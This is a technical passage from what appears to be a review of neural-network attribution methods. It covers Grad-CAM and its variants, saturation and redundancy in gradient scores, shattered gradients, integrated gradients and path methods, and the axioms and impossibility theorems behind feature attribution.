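| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Grad-CAM does better than a uniform map, but it still highlights an animal that had no influence on the prediction. The variants that do no better all keep a single weight for each channel and change only how they calculate it. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) uses a weighted combination of the positive gradients to find several objects of the same class. XGrad-CAM gives more weight to the gradient where the channel is more active. A channel's scores then add up to the same total as gradient times activation, apart from a constant factor, but the weight in the two-position example is still 0.

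*Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) uses no gradients. It sets a whole channel to zero, reruns the rest of the network, and weights the channel by the fall in the logit divided by the original logit. This avoids the error of the linear approximation but requires one rerun per channel. In the two-position example, however, removing the whole channel leaves $F$ at 5, so the weight is again 0.

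Ablation-CAM can also be wrong where Grad-CAM is exact. Suppose a network averages each of two channels over two positions and adds the averages to get the logit. If the first channel's activations are 2 and 0, and the second's are 0 and 4, the logit is $1 + 2 = 3$ and the positions contribute 1 and 2. Removing each channel in turn gives weights of $1/3$ and $2/3$, so the map's values are $2/3$ and $8/3$. The second position appears four times as important as the first, although it contributed only twice as much. This happens because the weight already reflects how active the channel is, and the method then multiplies it by the activation.

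*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of this family of methods, likewise finds no variant that is best at everything.

### What the finished map hides

Selvaraju and colleagues use a ReLU to discard negative values because they want to show only the evidence for a class, and they expect negative positions to belong to other classes. When they left out the ReLU, the localisation error for the top class rose from 59.7 to 75.0 percent. This is a good reason to use the ReLU for finding objects but not for explaining a logit, since a blank area may mean that no channel was active there, that the contributions cancelled, or that the evidence against the class was strong. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest a second map with the sign of the gradient reversed, which would distinguish strong evidence against the class from the other two cases.

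Taimeskhanov and colleagues study an untrained network with one convolutional layer and cut off the lower half of that layer's output, so that half can't affect the prediction. They prove that with more than 20 channels, Grad-CAM's expected value in that half is still positive, provided the image isn't blank there. The positive average comes from the ReLU. Because the weights are random, the value at such a position is as likely to be negative as positive before the ReLU, which then sets the negative values to zero. The theorem therefore shows that the map is not reliably blank where it should be, but we need the experiment on the trained network to know how much this matters in practice.

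Rescaling the map sets its brightest point to 1 whether the underlying score is 10 or 0.01, so the map no longer shows how strong the evidence is. Selvaraju and colleagues made an imperceptible change to a picture of a cat and a dog, after which VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" one below $10^{-16}$. Grad-CAM's maps for the two animals still located them. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as robustness, and it is for localisation, but the cat map doesn't show that the network assigned almost no probability to a cat.

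Enlarging the map makes it look more precise than it is. It contains only 196 separate values, and each belongs to an activation that depends on far more pixels than the block it covers. In the network with the blind spot, only five rows of the last layer still affect the output. After enlargement they cover about the top 88 rows of pixels, but their activations depend on the top 170. HiResCAM correctly gives the other nine rows a score of zero, so its enlarged map is blank over 61 percent of the image, although only 24 percent of the image has no effect. A bright block can also mislead, because its activation may depend on pixels outside the block. HiResCAM's guarantee therefore applies to positions in the last layer, not to pixels.

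### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a vector called a patch token. Attention heads mix information between these tokens and an extra classification token, and in the standard design only the classification token reaches the final classifier. Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM by treating each patch token as a position and each vector entry as a channel.

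Methods for applying Grad-CAM to vision transformers differ in which layer they use. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays* (2025) uses the last linear layer of the last block, and *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses the normalisation step after that block. In the standard design, patch tokens cannot affect the output after the last attention step, so their gradients at both layers are exactly zero. These methods can work only if the classifier also uses the patch tokens. A common alternative is to take the activations just before an attention step, where the patches can still influence the classification token.

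In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed maps for one picture of a terrier at many places in a standard vision transformer, with weights taken from either the average gradient of the patches or the gradient of the classification token. These choices allow well over 100 plausible maps for a single image and class. Some maps concentrated on the dog, some highlighted the background, and some in the final layer were nearly blank, so the term "Grad-CAM" doesn't specify which map a paper shows. Of the 175 papers they examined, 101 cited only methods for convolutional networks, and just 26 justified an adaptation to transformers or cited one.

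Recent tests also suggest that a Grad-CAM map can highlight the right region without accurately showing which pixels the output depends on. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) examined a network, part convolutional and part transformer, that outlines foot ulcers in photographs. Grad-CAM placed 87 percent of its map inside the true outline and localised the ulcers better than attention rollout, which multiplies the attention patterns of successive layers. But its faithfulness score over 200 images was $-0.116$. A negative score means that the output was higher on average while the researchers deleted the top-ranked pixels than while they added them to an empty image. The study concludes that attention rollout, despite its blurrier maps, better reflects what the transformer part computes.

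*DD-CAM* (2026) searches for the smallest set of units that preserves a decision. In its experiments, XGrad-CAM produced very compact maps but did poorly on a test of whether the highlighted regions were enough to maintain the prediction. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) proposes BiCAM, a method for vision transformers that retains evidence against a class. The researchers masked each image's 196 patches one by one, once from the most important down and once from the least important up, and took the difference between the average outputs. On ImageNet the difference was 0.382 for BiCAM, 0.369 for its closest rival and 0.269 for attention rollout. This kind of test favours signed scores, because a ReLU gives every patch that counts against the class the same score of zero.

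### Where Grad-CAM is still a reasonable choice

Grad-CAM's position scores before the ReLU are exact at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, DenseNet or GoogLeNet, because these networks end in global average pooling and one linear layer. For a network with one fully connected layer and no pooling, HiResCAM is exact and uses the same gradients, so there is little reason to average them. With several fully connected layers, neither method is guaranteed to be exact. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with the effect of covering patches of the image and found a rank correlation of only 0.254 over 2,510 images. Three earlier methods, including Class Activation Mapping, had lower correlations, and a variant that multiplies Grad-CAM's map by a modified pixel gradient had a slightly higher one, 0.261.

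Grad-CAM can also help researchers form hypotheses with little compute, since it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It reached only 82 percent accuracy on a more balanced test set. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and when the researchers checked the training images, they found that 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses without changing the number of images, accuracy rose to 90 percent.

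## Why can a decisive unit receive no credit?

A unit can determine a network's output and still get a score of zero, if the output no longer responds to small changes in that unit. The cause is *saturation*: the function has a flat region, where the gradient is near zero although a large change of the activation would change the output. A simple example is a sum with a ceiling:

$$F = \min(a + b,\ 1).$$

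*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses this function to illustrate the problem. A network can compute it with a single ReLU, as $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. When $a + b$ is below 1, the ReLU is on and the gradients with respect to $a$ and $b$ are both 1, but when the sum is above 1, the ReLU is off and both gradients are 0.

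| $a,\ b$ | $F$ | Gradient times activation | Fall when $a$ alone is removed | Fall when $b$ alone is removed | Fall when both are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3,\ 0.4$ | 0.7 | $0.3,\ 0.4$ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| $2,\ 0$ | 1 | $0,\ 0$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $0.8,\ 0.8$ | 1 | $0,\ 0$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| $1,\ 1$ | 1 | $0,\ 0$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At $(0.3, 0.4)$ the sum is below the ceiling and stays below it whatever we remove, so the function is linear over the whole range and the scores are exact. In the other rows, every score is zero.

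### Wrong estimates and redundant units

At $(2, 0)$, the method is wrong to give $a$ zero credit. Only $a$ keeps the output above zero, and rerunning the network once without it would show this. So $a$ is a false negative, meaning a component that has a large measured effect but that the method ranks as unimportant.

At $(1, 1)$ the scores match the ablations exactly. Removing either $a$ or $b$ alone changes nothing because the other is enough to reach the ceiling. Any objection to the two zeros therefore applies to single-unit ablation as much as to the gradient. At $(0.8, 0.8)$ both problems occur. The gradient misses an effect of 0.2 for each unit, and even the correct effects add up to only 0.4, while removing both units lowers the output by 1.

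*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects the redundant case to an old puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. If a cause is something the effect would not have happened without, neither rock caused the bottle to break. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller distinguishes it from preemption, where Suzy's rock arrives first but Billy's would have shattered the bottle if hers hadn't. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a case of preemption, so to find one by ablation, a researcher first has to disable the head it stands in for.

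The contribution of $a$ at $(1, 1)$ is 0 when measured with $b$ present, 1 when measured without $b$, and 0.5 when averaged over the two orders of adding the units. Each value is the correct answer to a different question. Someone who wants to delete one unit to make the network faster needs the 0. Someone who wants to list the units that compute a behaviour would leave out both $a$ and $b$ if they used the 0.

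The split is even less obvious when the activations are unequal. At $(1, 3)$, averaging over the two orders again gives 0.5 each, while integrated gradients along a straight line from zero give 0.25 and 0.75. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares the two rules on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where they also disagree, and calls the preference for one over the other "somewhat subjective".

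In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and suggested that when an effect has several causes, they usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) tries to separate these cases by sorting a circuit's connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates, then removing one or two connections into the same node. For ADDER gates, removing two changed the output much more than removing one. The type of gate can depend on the input, since $\min(a+b, 1)$ is an ADDER when $a+b<1$ and an OR gate at $(1,1)$.

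Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found redundancy inside the attention heads of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. An attention score helps set how much a head reads from each token. If two tokens carry similar information, lowering one score makes the head read more from the other. In the cases they identified, ablating the two largest scores together usually had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each separately. They found such cases in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input, though this count depends on cut-offs they chose to get examples to plot. In their view, whether an attribution method should estimate the joint effect or the separate effects depends on the causal question.

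### The sensitivity axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues turned the objection to saturated scores into an axiom called *Sensitivity(a)*. If an input and a baseline differ in just one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Their counterexample for gradients is $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ with the input $x = 2$ and the baseline 0. The output changes from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. This is the example above with $b = 0$, so the score at $(2, 0)$ violates the axiom. The axiom concerns inputs, but as before we can apply it to a hidden layer.

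Sensitivity(a) does not determine the scores in the redundant case. Two features differ between $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, and the output is the same at $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, so neither comparison meets the axiom's conditions. Single-unit ablation satisfies the axiom and still gives both units zero. Completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the change in output, is stronger. If only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must receive the whole change, so completeness implies Sensitivity(a). At $(1, 1)$, with a baseline of zero, completeness requires the two scores to total 1 but does not determine how to divide that total between them.

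DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, meets this requirement by replacing each unit's slope with the change in its output from a baseline divided by the change in its input. Between the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 1)$, the number going into the ReLU falls from 1 to $-1$ and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is therefore $-1/-2 = 0.5$, whereas the slope at $(1, 1)$ is 0. Passing this ratio back gives $a$ and $b$ a credit of 0.5 each, and at $(2, 0)$ the same procedure gives them 1 and 0. Sundararajan and colleagues object that such ratios do not obey the chain rule, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways can get different scores.

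### Nearly flat is bad enough

The axiom asks only for a score other than zero, which is a low bar. A smooth function can clear it and still get almost no credit. Take

$$F = 1 - e^{-5x}.$$

At $x = 1$ the change from zero is 0.993. The gradient is $5e^{-5} = 0.034$, so gradient times activation is also 0.034, about 1/29 of the actual change.

| $x$ | Change in $F$ from zero | Gradient times activation |
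|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.095 | 0.090 |
| 0.2 | 0.632 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.205 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.0005 |

As $x$ increases past 0.2, the score falls while the contribution keeps rising. At $x = 1$, this unit would rank below a unit with a purely linear effect of 0.05, and increasing $x$ further would lower its rank even more.

### Where flat regions come from

Some common functions level off by design. The sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, maps any number to between 0 and 1. Its slope is $\sigma(1 - \sigma)$, which is at most 0.25 and only 0.007 at $z = 5$. The function tanh does the same between $-1$ and 1, and its slope at $z = 3$ is 0.01. Older recurrent networks use both as gates that control what the network remembers, and *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, cites these gates as a case where gradients vanish. The softmax, which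 turns logits into probabilities, levels off when one option has nearly all the probability. Attention heads also use softmax, so attention can saturate in the same way.

A ReLU never levels off at the top, so a ReLU network needs a combination of units to make a ceiling. In $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$, the constant outside the ReLU sets the ceiling's height, and the bias inside it sets the value of $a + b$ at which the output reaches the ceiling. Without biases, as we saw earlier, doubling every activation in a layer doubles the output, so the output cannot level off as the whole layer grows. But one activation can still meet a ceiling that another one sets. For activations that are never negative, the bias-free formula

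$$b - \text{ReLU}(b - a) = \min(a, b)$$

has an output of 1 at $a = 3$, $b = 1$. Gradient times activation gives 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. These scores have the right sum, yet removing $a$ would lower the output to 0.

A ReLU is flat below its threshold, so its gradient there is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a ReLU with a bias of $-10$. Gradient times activation is 0 just below an activation of 10 and slightly more than 10 just above it, although the output is still close to zero. Similarly, if the activation is 9 and the counterfactual input would make it 15, patching raises the output by 5, but the change estimated from the gradient at 9 is zero.

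Training may make saturation more likely for the features that matter most. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) suggest that the gradients of important features flatten only later in training, once the network has learned those features well enough to put the input far from the decision boundary. They did not test this hypothesis.

### How flat are trained networks?

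In the same paper, Sundararajan and colleagues measured saturation in GoogLeNet, which they call Inception. They took 30 random ImageNet images, multiplied all pixel values by a factor $\alpha$, and tracked the network's outputs as $\alpha$ rose from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The probability of the top class levelled off for every image, usually by about $\alpha = 0.2$. The logits levelled off too, so the softmax was not the only cause.

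They also compared each hidden layer's activations on the dimmed image with those on the original. At mixed5b, the last hidden layer, the cosine distance was below 0.01 once $\alpha$ passed 0.6. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so the angle was less than about 8 degrees. For vectors of equal length, that still allows a small difference, up to 14 percent of their length. Cosine distance ignores changes in length, but the Euclidean distance between the vectors leveled off too.

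This experiment scales everything at once, which limits what it can tell us about individual scores. By the chain rule, the slope of the curve at the original image is

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} F(\alpha x)\Big|_{\alpha = 1} = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

The right side is the sum of gradient times input over all pixels. A flat curve therefore means the scores add up to roughly zero, although the output they should explain is far from zero. Individual scores can still be large if they cancel out. In a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera" with probability 0.994, most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability to 0.997.

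Saturation distorts a hidden layer's scores only if it occurs between that layer and the target. The scores at mixed5b, for example, are exact however flat the network is between the pixels and that layer. This may partly explain why gradient times activation did well in a test by Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*. They took GoogLeNet's ten top-scoring channels for each of 100 images and removed them one at a time. The scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the fall in the logit. But this test can't detect false negatives, because if saturation had reduced a channel's score to zero, that channel would not be among the top ten. Dhamdhere and colleagues also note that removing channels one by one resembles taking a gradient, which favours gradient times activation.

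The amount of saturation differs between networks. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a protein, the 2016 paper found the output flat only for $\alpha$ above 0.9. A recurrent language model's output was flat near the full input on nearly all of 20 test passages. It predicted "than" after "the shareholders claimed more" with a probability of 0.53, but the gradient score for "more" was $-0.0009$. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from an image classifier in which the logit rises from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the path from a black image.

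In trained networks, it is often unclear which features a correct score should pick out. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by hand-setting the weights of LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read one symbol at a time and keep a running memory. One of them checks whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. It keeps counters that change in steps of $\tanh(u)$, so Hao could increase the saturation by raising $u$.

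For the string "accb", the "a" and the "b" decide the answer. Between $u = 4$ and $u = 8$, the logit rose only from 0.761 to 0.762, but the gradient-times-input map stopped highlighting the "b" and became zero everywhere. Over the same range, the slope of tanh fell from 0.0013 to 0.0000005. Integrated gradients still gave non-zero scores at $u = 64$. In a second network, which matches brackets and relies on an extremely saturated tanh, all the gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, gave zero for every symbol.

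The string "aacb" reproduces the case of $(1, 1)$. Either "a" is enough to complete the pair, so both get zero from gradient times input and from removing them one at a time. Hao counts this as a failure to highlight relevant letters, though the removal scores correctly measure the effect of each removal. These experiments prove that a network can classify perfectly while its gradient maps are blank. They don't show how often trained networks come close to this, since the weights were chosen to saturate the gates.

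Evidence from transformers is thinner. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined one connection in a GPT-2 model on the Mary-and-John task. Its gradient was near zero at the normal activation and over the first and last fifths of the straight line from there to the counterfactual value. A score computed at the normal activation would therefore give this connection almost no importance, although it belongs to the circuit. The example covers a single connection sampled at five steps, so it shows that the problem occurs in language models but not how common it is. The redundancy that Edin and colleagues measured is better evidence for newer models, but only for attention scores.

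### Shattered gradients

Gradients can also fail by being noisy, which is a different problem from being too small. Consider

$$F = a + 0.01 \sin(1000a).$$

The output never differs from $a$ by more than 0.01, but the gradient, $1 + 10\cos(1000a)$, ranges from $-9$ to 11. Gradient times activation is 6.6 at $a = 1$ and $-8.9$ at $a = 1.002$, while ablation gives almost exactly 1 at both points.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed that deep ReLU networks with random weights have gradients of this kind. They built networks that took one number as input and had 200 neurons per layer, then computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, where each value is unrelated to its neighbours.

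Their theorem considers a hidden neuron $L$ layers below the output of a plain ReLU network, and two inputs that each activate half the neurons in every layer, with a quarter active for both. The variance of the neuron's gradient is 1 at any depth, so the gradients do not vanish, but the correlation between the gradients at the two inputs is $1/2^L$, or about 0.001 for ten layers. In residual networks, where each layer adds its output to a running total, the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$ if the network also uses batch normalization, which rescales the activations. For 100 layers they predict a correlation of about 0.1, or about 0.7 if each layer's addition is scaled to a tenth of its size.

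These results apply to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. Transformers also have a running total, the residual stream, so the rate for plain networks is probably too pessimistic for them. However, the theorem for residual networks doesn't cover attention or the kind of normalization transformers use.

Averaging the gradient over a small range around the activation can distinguish the two problems. For the sine example, the average slope between 0.9 and 1.1 is within 0.1 of the correct value of 1, because the swings cancel. For $1 - e^{-5x}$, the average over the same range is 0.035, almost the same as the slope at 1, because the neighbouring points are about as flat. An average corrects for saturation only if it extends far enough to include the part of the function that still rises.

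## What do integrated gradients fix in a hidden layer, and at what price?

Integrated gradients replace the gradient at the current activations with its average along a path from a baseline. Take a hidden layer with activations $h$ and baseline $h'$, and let $F$ be the function that the rest of the network computes from that layer. The score of unit $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (h_i - h'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}\big(h' + t(h-h')\big)\,dt.$$

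Sundararajan and colleagues proposed the method for inputs, but as before we can treat a hidden layer as the input to whatever follows it. Completeness takes one line to prove, because the scores add up to the integral of a derivative:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 \nabla F\cdot(h-h')\,dt = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt}F\big(h'+t(h-h')\big)\,dt = F(h)-F(h').$$

The proof needs $F$ to be continuous and to have a gradient at almost every point of the path. The average includes the part of the function that still rises, so a saturated unit can get credit. Here are some of the small functions from earlier, with a baseline of zero:

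| Function | Activations | Gradient times activation | Integrated gradients | Fall in output when each is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1-e^{-5x}$ | $x=1$ | 0.034 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| $\text{ReLU}(a-1)$ | $a=3$ | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| $ab$ | $a=2,\ b=3$ | $6,\ 6$ | $3,\ 3$ | $6,\ 6$ |
| $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$ | $a=2,\ b=1$ | $2,\ -1$ | $2,\ -1$ | $1,\ -1$ |

Completeness forces the score of a single activation to equal the effect of ablating it, but with two activations it fixes only the sum of their scores. For the product, whose output is 6, integrated gradients give each factor a score of 3, although removing either one would reduce the output to 0. For $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$, integrated gradients give the same scores as linear attribution.

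### Three paths to the same activations

The formula above moves the whole layer in a straight line, but other routes lead from the baseline to the same activations. If $h(t)$ is the state of the layer at stage $t$ of a route, the score becomes

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}\big(h(t)\big)\,\frac{dh_i}{dt}\,dt.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call methods of this form path methods. All of them satisfy completeness, by the same proof.

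Dhamdhere and colleagues move the input along a straight path, for example by brightening an image from black, which changes the hidden activations too. They take the integrated gradients of the pixels, use the chain rule to split each pixel's credit among the hidden units it flows through, and add up each unit's shares to get its *conductance*. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) explains that this is the path formula with $h(t)$ equal to the activations that the partly brightened image produces. The path these activations follow is usually curved.

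A researcher can instead move one unit from its baseline to its actual value and hold the rest of the layer at its actual values. Only $h_i$ changes, so the integrand is the whole derivative of $F$ along the path, and the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

$$\int_{h'_i}^{h_i}\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}\,dh_i = F(h) - F(h \text{ with } h_i \text{ set to } h'_i).$$

If $h'_i$ comes from a counterfactual input, the right side is exactly the effect of activation patching with its sign reversed. Approximating the integral by sampling points gives the same number up to numerical error. Integrating along this path is therefore of little practical use, since patching gives the answer in one rerun. But it shows that gradient times activation amounts to estimating the patching effect from a single point of the integral.

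The ceiling function $F = \min(a+b,\ 1)$ shows how the straight whole-layer path and the single-unit path differ. At $(2, 0)$ the two paths coincide for $a$, because $b$ is zero throughout. The slope with respect to $a$ is 1 until $a$ reaches 1, halfway along, and 0 afterwards, so the average slope is 0.5 and $a$ scores $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. At $(1, 1)$ the whole-layer path raises both units together and reaches the ceiling when each is at 0.5, so each scores 0.5. The single-unit path for $a$ holds $b$ at 1, so the output is at the ceiling from the start and $a$ scores 0.

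| $a,\ b$ | Whole-layer path | Single-unit path |
|---|---|---|
| $2,\ 0$ | $1,\ 0$ | $1,\ 0$ |
| $0.8,\ 0.8$ | $0.5,\ 0.5$ | $0.2,\ 0.2$ |
| $1,\ 1$ | $0.5,\ 0.5$ | $0,\ 0$ |

At $(1, 1)$, we can't tell from either answer alone that the two units are redundant. The zeros correctly predict that removing one unit doesn't change the output, but two units that the network never uses would also get zeros. The halves correctly divide the joint effect of 1, but the linear function $0.5a + 0.5b$ would also give 0.5 to each unit, even though removing one there lowers the output by 0.5.

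Conductance also depends on what happens before the layer. Suppose a single input $x$ rises from 0 to 1, with $a = x$ and $b = \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$. Both units end at 1, but $b$ stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$. The sum $a + b$ reaches the ceiling at $x = 2/3$, so the units' scores are their values at that point, $2/3$ for $a$ and $1/3$ for $b$. The later layers use both units in the same way, but $a$ gets twice the credit because it turned on earlier as the input grew.

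Conductance can give a unit a nonzero score even when its activation is zero at both ends of the path because, as Lundstrom and colleagues note, a hidden unit's activation can rise and then fall along the way. Suppose $h = \min(x,\ 1-x)$, $k = x$, and the target is $hk$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $h$ starts and ends at zero, but conductance gives $h$ a score of $-0.25$ and $k$ a score of $0.25$. The output is also zero at both ends, and setting $h$ to zero on the actual input changes nothing. The other two paths give both units a score of zero.

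### When averaging changes nothing

The scores for $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$ don't change because, in a ReLU network without biases, the gradient is the same at every point on the straight line to zero. Integrated gradients average the gradient along this line, so with a zero baseline they equal gradient times activation. In $\min(a, b)$ at $(3, 1)$, for example, $b$ still gets the full credit of 1 and $a$ gets zero, although removing $a$ would lower the output to 0.

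Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) use this shortcut in *The Local Interaction Basis*, where they score connections between neighbouring layers to graph how features interact. They first rewrite the network so that every layer returns zero when its input is zero, by treating biases as part of the activations. With ReLUs, they can then evaluate the gradient once instead of computing the integral. They found this a good approximation for GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and used it throughout.

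However, treating a bias as an activation can bring the old problem back. The ceiling function can be written as $\min(a+b,\ c)$ with $c = 1$. Suppose the path raises $c$ from zero along with $a$ and $b$. At $(2, 0)$, the sum $a+b$ is above $c$ throughout the path, so $c$ determines the output and receives all the credit. The score for $a$, which was 1 when the ceiling was fixed, is now 0. At $(1, 1)$, the scores for $a$ and $b$ fall from 1/2 each to 0. Both calculations use integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and satisfy completeness, and they differ only in whether they treat the bias as an activation.

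### Do a few requirements single out the method?

The main theoretical argument for integrated gradients is that no other method meets certain reasonable requirements. Sundararajan and colleagues adapted it from the economics of cost sharing, where the problem is to divide the cost of a project among participants with different demands. They took four requirements:

- Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
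- A unit that the function doesn't depend on gets zero.
- If a network is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- The scores satisfy completeness.

They claimed that only path methods meet all four, citing a theorem Friedman published in 2004. They also claimed that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable units with equal values.

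Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claim about path methods is false in the form that Friedman's theorem supports. The theorem covers only paths that never double back, and it assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody's share is negative. In a neural network, the output can fall as an activation grows, and scores can be negative. Without Friedman's assumptions, a path that doubles back also meets the four requirements. Lundstrom and colleagues repair the result by adding the requirement that no unit gets a negative score if moving any unit from its baseline towards its actual value never lowers the output. For smooth functions, the methods that qualify are then exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never double back.

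That family is still large. It includes the *Shapley value*, which switches the units from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages each unit's effect over every possible order. The argument from equal credit is also incomplete, since other single paths treat interchangeable units equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) also require that scores stay the same when we shift or rescale a unit and adjust the function to match. The straight line is then the only path that qualifies among single paths that never double back.

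Apollo Research's LessWrong post *Interpretability: Integrated Gradients is a decent attribution method* gives an argument designed for hidden layers. It adds consistency under a change of axes to the original four requirements. The directions in a hidden layer's activation space are often arbitrary, so we may rotate the axes until one of them points along the activation vector. All the other components are then zero, and the post requires that the one active component receive full credit. A path that left the straight line would make an inactive component nonzero before returning it to zero, and for some functions that component would receive credit.

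This is a good reason to prefer the straight line to a bent one, but as stated it doesn't prove uniqueness. The post relies on Friedman's theorem, so its argument needs the same repair. It also assumes that the path stays the same when we rotate the axes. If we instead recompute the Shapley value in the rotated axes, only one component differs from the baseline, and that component gets all the attribution. The Shapley value therefore meets all five requirements, read literally, even though it generally disagrees with integrated gradients in the original axes.

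Single-unit ablation meets every requirement except completeness. It depends only on the function, assigns zero to an unused unit, respects weighted sums, and gives the whole effect to the active component after the rotation. Completeness is therefore the only one of the five requirements that favours integrated gradients over ablation, which researchers use as their standard measurement. Commenters on the post disagreed about whether completeness matters. One thought that we don't need it and saw no sensible way to achieve it. Another replied that the scores are not properly normalised without some such constraint, and added that the title deliberately claimed only a "decent" method.

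Even the requirement about identical functions has an exception. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, with a zero baseline, the gradient doesn't exist anywhere on the straight path, so the score is undefined. Software still returns a score, but it depends on how we write the function. If the ReLU's slope at zero is set to 0, as in common software, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ gives all the credit to $x_2$, while $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$ gives it all to $x_1$. Exact ties may be rare, but the score also jumps near them. The first unit gets all the credit at $(1,\ 0.999)$ and none at $(0.999,\ 1)$.

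Sarpong and Commey think the case for integrated gradients is stronger because several sets of requirements lead to the same method, but they note that each proof considers only a class of methods chosen in advance.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) argues that completeness can make scores less useful. The paper examines whether a score tells us how the output responds to a small change in a feature, for example whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output. Its theorems cover every method that satisfies completeness and a weak form of the requirement about sums, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on the Shapley value.

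Integrated gradients can give two functions the same score even when a small change in the activation moves them in opposite directions. Let the activation $x$ be 1 and its baseline 0. Let $F_1 = x$, and let $F_2$ rise as $3x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and then fall as $2 - x$. Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the activation, so by completeness both scores are 1. But raising the activation slightly raises $F_1$ and lowers $F_2$, and the gradients at the activation, 1 and $-1$, reflect this difference.

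The general proof follows the same plan. For any behaviour near the input and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a function that has both, by choosing how it behaves between the neighbourhood and the baseline. Now imagine a test that uses the score to choose between two hypotheses about the local behaviour. Its *sensitivity* is the probability that it detects the alternative hypothesis when that is true, and its *specificity* is the probability that it keeps the original hypothesis when that is true, each taken for the least favourable function. The theorem states that

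$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

A coin toss that ignores the network achieves 1. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include the constructed functions, which is true of ReLU networks of reasonable size. It doesn't apply to a last hidden layer followed by a linear map, because every method is exact there.

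The theorem describes the worst case, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that it doesn't rule out that training may avoid such functions, so they offer two further kinds of evidence. First, they consider the simple family $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For certain baselines, the sign of any complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time. Second, they trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range, and compared the networks' responses with the scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was near chance.

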